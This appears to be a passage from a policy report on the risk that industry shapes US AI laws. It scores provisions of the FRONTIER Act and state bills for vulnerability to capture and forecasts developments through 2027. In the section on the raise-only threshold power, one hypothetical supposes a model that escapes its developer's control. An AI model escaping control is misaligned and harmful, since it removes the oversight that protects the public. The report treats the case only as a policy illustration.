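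Anthropic (2025) said in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A law that requires what a company already does costs it little and may cost a newcomer more. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this as a motive. Some rules also fit one business model better than another. For example, a company can promise to shut down models it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights it has published.

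The best reply to the charge that these laws keep out competitors is that they exempt small companies. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can grow very large before it must have a safety framework. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

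Anthropic's record doesn't fit the charge well either. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would have welcomed SB 1047's heavier duties, but Anthropic asked for lighter ones. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company urged members of Congress in 2025 to vote against the ban on state AI laws, which angered White House officials. Anthropic may have acted on principle or to keep state duties on its competitors, and we can't tell which from the lobbying alone.

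Current evidence only weakly supports the claim that these laws keep competitors out. The claim would be much stronger if a bill required developers to get a license, removed the size thresholds or restricted open-weight models. The worry about corrosive capture is better supported. A leading company can support a safety law and still limit it to what the company already does. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, and Anthropic's federal draft would have let evaluators certify themselves.

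### Three changes

#### A correction: fine-tuning in SB 1047

An earlier version of SB 1047 could have made a company that fine-tuned another developer's large model responsible for the result if it used enough computing power. Start-ups and open-source developers objected that the bill's duties might fall on firms that had only adapted a model. In August 2024 Wiener added a second condition: the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million.

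This change came from industry pressure and made the bill better. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold based only on computing power would have covered steadily smaller firms. A neutral expert would probably have suggested something similar, and it is hard to think of a much narrower fix. The FRONTIER Act might benefit from the same one. Responsibility for cheaper modifications stayed mainly with the original developer, so the likely losers were large companies that publish their model weights, such as Meta, which opposed the bill publicly and was well able to make its case.

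#### Probable capture: the liability shield in SB 3444

Illinois senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore have blocked suits over ordinary negligence in such cases.

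Oddly, the bill's liability shield could have let a careless company lose a negligence suit if its model injured 90 people but protected it if the model injured 100, unless the victims could prove recklessness. According to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, so a small developer would have got no protection. Supporters could still say that unlimited liability might discourage useful releases.

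Liability experts criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026) for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", though Weil has worked on bills to increase developers' liability and is not neutral. Federal law already has a narrower model for nuclear power companies. Since 1957 it has limited their liability but required them to carry insurance and contribute to a fund for victims. SB 3444 would have left a negligent developer's victims with no compensation from the developer.

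The evidence of industry action is unusually good. Cunningham described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", and the company testified for it. But Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that in May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield and had only been silent about it. Testimony in favor of a bill is hard to treat as silence on its central provision. Still, nobody has published a document showing who wrote the shield, and the legislature passed SB 315 instead, so policy never shifted. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this was at most an attempt at capture.

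#### Unclear: the rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul's December 2025 rewrite of the RAISE Act addressed a real problem, since New York and California would otherwise have had different rules for the same few companies. It also removed a ban on releasing dangerous models. That ban depended on whether a risk was "unreasonable", and experts disagree about whether anyone can yet measure this reliably enough to enforce the ban.

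But consistency did not require removing the ban. New York could have copied California's definitions and reporting forms and kept its own rule on releases, perhaps delaying it until testing standards existed. The parents who had asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged had a chance to make their case, but nobody outside the talks could comment on the final deal.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what industry did. According to Transformer, industry opposition had already led to the removal of a requirement for outside audits from an earlier version of the bill, but that does not show that a company asked Hochul for the California text. Emails between her office and the companies from June to December 2025 might show whether one did, and the public can request them under New York's Freedom of Information Law.

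## Where AI legislation is most open to capture

An aide with one afternoon to read an AI bill cannot test every clause for capture, so it helps to know which to read first. The cases and studies so far suggest six features that make a provision easier for an industry to shape. Scoring provisions on these features gives a rough reading order. The scores and probabilities below are this report's judgment. Nobody has tested the scale, and a difference of one point means little.

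### Six factors

Each provision gets 0, 1 or 2 on each factor, for a maximum of 12.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 2 if |
|---|---|---|
| Low public attention | National news covers it regularly | Only specialists follow it |
| Technical difficulty | Anyone can see what it does | Reading it takes a lawyer and a technical expert |
| Few firms gain | Thousands of firms share the benefit | A handful get most of it |
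| No equally expert opponent | Well-staffed groups are watching it | No group has made it a priority |
| Late or delegated drafting | The text is public well before the vote | A last-minute deal, an agency or a private body settles it |
| Hard to reverse | An official can undo it quickly | Only Congress can undo it |

There is fairly good evidence that legislation is easier to capture when it gets little attention. Culpepper's study of takeover rules supports this, and McKay found that contributions were more closely linked to committee amendments than to public votes. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbyists with no active opponents usually failed. McKay's work also supports the claim that capture is easier when few firms are involved. Two state cases support the claim that expert opponents make capture harder. Google got Michigan's definition of a carmaker widened because it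 was following the bill, while consumer advocates heard about Virginia's privacy bill only shortly before it passed.

Late or delegated drafting accounts for the most cases, including New York City's hiring rule, California's privacy rules and the rewriting of the RAISE Act. A federal privacy bill is another example. In June 2024 a new draft appeared just after 5 p.m., and IAPP reported that its drafters had deleted the section on "civil rights and algorithms", which would have barred discriminatory uses of personal data and required basic AI governance. Rumors about the section had circulated before the release, so people with good contacts had a head start.

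Support for the other two factors is thinner. Hertel-Fernandez showed that state legislators rely on model bills when they lack time and staff, but that finding concerns legislators, not the difficulty of the text. No study here supports the factor on reversal, which rests on two old federal provisions that remain in force in some form, the 1978 airline preemption clause and the 1957 limit on nuclear companies' liability. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI definitions within two years.

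The factors also overlap, because a technically difficult clause tends to have fewer expert opponents. The scale is based on these cases, so its agreement with them does not validate it.

### Who will write the next bills

Democrats will control both chambers of the Congress that opens in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Any AI law in 2027 will therefore need Republican support, and Republicans will probably ask for limits on regulation in return.

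Congress has not settled which members will draft AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on December 1, has not said whether he supports a joint committee. A dedicated panel could hire staff who know the subject, so members would have less need for companies to draft text for free.

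Three bills are already competing for attention. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain, all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers but would require a license before a developer released an advanced model.
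- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version of the bill they wrote together.

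The outgoing Congress could also still act. Dayen (2026) reports in *An Actual One Big, Not So Beautiful Bill* that its leaders are discussing a single year-end bill that "could hide unpopular measures". In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would use this Congress's final weeks to force through an AI bill of their choosing. One candidate, a reported bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, looked far from a deal at the time.

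Meanwhile, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and Colorado's SB 189 all take effect in January 2027, when businesses must also begin to follow California's rules on automated decisions. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028. Some details are still open, and Bullock notes that the RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services some power to write rules.

More state bills are likely. Democrats flipped six governorships in November, giving them 30, and took full control of six more states. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow.

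### What AI companies are spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. These figures come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the watchdog group POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

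These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, including chip exports in Nvidia's case, so they do not measure spending on any one bill. Totals from different sources are also hard to combine. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending at $3.17 million in the second quarter and reported that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for all three companies, and subtracting Stan's figure leaves about $2.9 million for Nvidia. If Anthropic spent more than that, OpenAI spent under $0.3 million, which seems unlikely. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

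Campaign spending was much larger. Before the midterms, AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors included Anthropic, OpenAI, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Campaign Legal Center compares their approach to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which has spent heavily on elections to resist strict regulation.

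Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, since the $180 million includes money from Anthropic, which has supported several state safety laws. The donors disagree about how much regulation they want, so they will not all push for the same clause. Donors can also back friendly candidates in both parties, so the Democrats' victory does not show that the spending failed. Members drafting bills in 2027 will also be thinking about their next campaigns, and Transformer's Veronica Irwin expects AI money in 2028 to far exceed the midterm total.

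### The scores

The columns follow the order of the six factors: attention, difficulty, few firms, no expert opponent, late or delegated drafting, and reversal.

| Provision | Att. | Diff. | Few | Opp. | Late | Rev. | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power only to raise thresholds | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Who licenses and pays evaluators | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Automated decisions in state bills | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
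| Compute and revenue thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| "New substantive obligations" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Provisos in savings clauses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Liability shield for verifiers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Liability shield for developers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Headline preemption clause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The top three provisions stay at the top if any one factor is left out, though they sometimes tie with others. A reasonable reader might score one of them two points lower, which would change the order.

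#### The power only to raise thresholds

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, which lets an official raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, has drawn little public criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, led its response to the July bill with preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Only a few companies would gain from section 3(f), and the official could raise the thresholds without another vote in Congress.

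A mistaken increase could also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 then escapes its developer's control. A developer could argue that the act does not authorize decreases, even back to 10^26. The department would answer that agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, and a court would have to decide.

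#### Who licenses and pays evaluators

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would bar the yearly auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still hire and pay the auditor. The rules would be stricter for the licensed verifiers of the very large developers. Applicants for a license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. A verifier would lose its license if models it approved turned out to be too risky, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on whether verifiers remain independent, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

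These are good rules, but a verifier would have very few possible customers. If five developers paid it equal fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. That loss would come soon after a harsh assessment, while the penalty for a lenient one would come only if something later went wrong. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules, and most outsiders could not judge whether a verifier's proposed methods were any good. However, LawAI and the auditing institute AVERI follow the subject, and it got some press coverage after the leak of Anthropic's draft, which had no licensing.

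#### Automated decisions in state bills

Definitions of automated decisions have the longest record of becoming narrower after a law has passed. Understanding them takes some technical knowledge, because their effect depends on how people use a system's score. They score only 1 for "few firms" because they affect thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, though a small number of software companies have the most reason to care about the wording. Unions and consumer groups oppose narrow definitions and know the subject well, but they have to follow it in many states at once.

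#### The other provisions

Lawmakers choose compute and revenue thresholds in public, and capable safety groups defend them, as they did in California. But the revenue threshold in SB 53 rose to $500 million, and the bill's supporters never got it lowered.

The phrase "new substantive obligations" would decide which state safety laws survive, so it matters a great deal to a few developers. It scores 0 for lack of an expert opponent because state attorneys general would have a strong interest in fighting a broad reading in court. Provisos in savings clauses also score 0 on that factor because lawyers dismantled the Blackburn-Cruz condition within a day. These provisos score high on late drafting because sponsors often add them to win a last vote.

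The liability shield for developers is the easiest of these provisions to attack. A proposal to stop people from suing a company whose AI injured them is easy to understand, and trial lawyers have the skill and motive to explain it. The shield for licensed verifiers in section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act has received much less attention, although it would also bar claims that victims might have won under state law.

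### Why the headline preemption clause scores lowest

AI companies have sought federal preemption of state laws more openly than anything else in these bills, but it has had little success. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one version in 2025, and negotiators left another out of the defense bill. Roll Call put the June 2026 draft's three-year ban in its headline, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", an accurate description that voters can easily understand. None of the three bills from late 2026 would preempt stronger state laws.

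Public attention also explains the pattern. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a *New York Times*/Siena poll asked people to name their most important issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers. The polls suggest that many voters will notice a national ban on state AI laws but few will follow an argument about a verifier's funding. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills before Congress this year, so even specialists have to choose what to read.

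Despite its low score, the preemption clause would probably do more damage than any other provision in the table if it passed, so opponents are right to keep watching it. But focusing on it leaves them less attention for other changes. Between June and July 2026, critics of the Obernolte-Trahan bill won a much narrower preemption clause, but the same revision removed the clause's three-year limit. A company that expects to lose on preemption can still ask for a higher threshold or a lighter audit in exchange for its support.

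Broadband Breakfast asks whether the trade group CCIA would accept a federal floor, and what industry would give up in exchange for preemption. If Congress sets a floor, the next low-profile dispute will probably be over how courts decide which of two laws is "more protective".

### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The highest-scoring provision gets the lowest probability of the three because Congress would have to move a bill first.

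#### A raise-only power advances: 25%

There is perhaps a 24% chance that, by December 31, 2027, a congressional committee approves or Congress enacts a frontier AI bill whose coverage thresholds officials can raise but not lower. This is the product of two estimates. The first is perhaps a 60% chance that a committee approves any frontier bill with adjustable thresholds, since Democrats have promised action but still have to settle which committee is in charge. The second is perhaps a 40% chance that the raise-only power survives if a committee does approve such a bill. The July text contained that power and few people objected, but Trahan has been making the bill stricter.

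The full text of Trahan's revision will be the first test. The forecast should fall to about 10% if the text lets the Under Secretary raise or lower the thresholds, and rise to at least 50% if it keeps the word "increase" and the bill is scheduled for markup.

As a safeguard, Section 3(f) could say "adjust" instead of "increase", and the duty to review whether "an increase" is warranted could refer to "a change". The bill's comment period and 180-day delay would still give companies plenty of warning.

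#### Developers keep choosing and paying unlicensed evaluators: 70%

Companies would benefit if, at the end of 2027, no federal or state government in the US is licensing evaluators of frontier models and developers still choose and pay their own. The July bill would have required licenses for the verifiers of the largest developers, and each year without licensing makes the informal arrangement more normal.

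Practice is already ahead of the rules. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. For licensing rules to be due by the end of 2027, Congress would have to enact a bill with the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline by about July 4 of that year. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

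The probability is not higher mainly because the task force could publish a list of approved auditors. Either that or a state law giving an agency the power to license auditors would prove the forecast wrong. Illinois has the most reason to pass such a law before its audits begin in 2028.

The best safeguard is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Developers could pay a fee into a common fund, and the regulator would assign an evaluator and pay it a fixed amount. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a similar idea on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors hired by the factories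 themselves, as was usual, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The effect could well be smaller for AI, because a model's risk is much harder to measure than smoke and few evaluators are qualified to measure it.

#### A state or city narrows a definition of automated decisions: 60%

An amendment, rule or official guidance that narrows an existing definition counts toward this forecast, as does a new law that covers a tool only if it is the controlling factor in a decision or substantially replaces human judgment.

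New York City narrowed its definition in 2023, California in 2025 and Colorado in 2026. If such changes occur at random at that rate of three in four years, a rough estimate of the chance of at least one more before the end of 2027 is about 55%. Colorado is a doubtful case because nobody knows yet how courts will read "materially influences", and without it the estimate falls to about 40%. The true rate is probably higher, because these counts include only well-known cases and more laws are now in force for companies to challenge. Democratic gains in the states lower the rate, though less than one might expect, because Democrats governed all three places when the definitions changed.

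Most state legislatures finish their work by early summer. If none has narrowed a definition by July 2027, and no agency has proposed narrowing one, the probability should fall to about 30%. If New York City widens its rule after the Comptroller's criticism, that would also be evidence that the trend has reversed.

Legislators can protect a definition by putting worked examples in the statute. A hiring law could state that it covers a score that a recruiter reads before deciding whom to interview, even if the recruiter also reads the résumés. An agency could still interpret the rest of the definition, but it could not exclude such a score.

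### Safeguards for the remaining provisions

The other six provisions also have fixes that a committee could adopt without rewriting the bill:

| Provision | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Compute and revenue thresholds | Before any vote on a number, committee staff publish a list of the companies and models it would cover and those it would drop |
| "New substantive obligations" | The act names the state laws it cancels and leaves all others in force |
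| Provisos in savings clauses | A company that relies on a proviso has to prove that it applies |
| Liability shield for verifiers | The shield covers only verifiers that followed their approved plan and carry insurance |
| Liability shield for developers | Any limit on lawsuits comes with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, as it does for nuclear power |
| Headline preemption clause | The clause expires after three years unless Congress renews it |

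The list of covered companies would probably be the easiest of these to produce, and would also help with the other provisions. Staff can compile most of it from public estimates of revenue and training compute. If the estimates are uncertain, the committee can ask the companies, and a refusal to answer would be worth knowing about before the vote.
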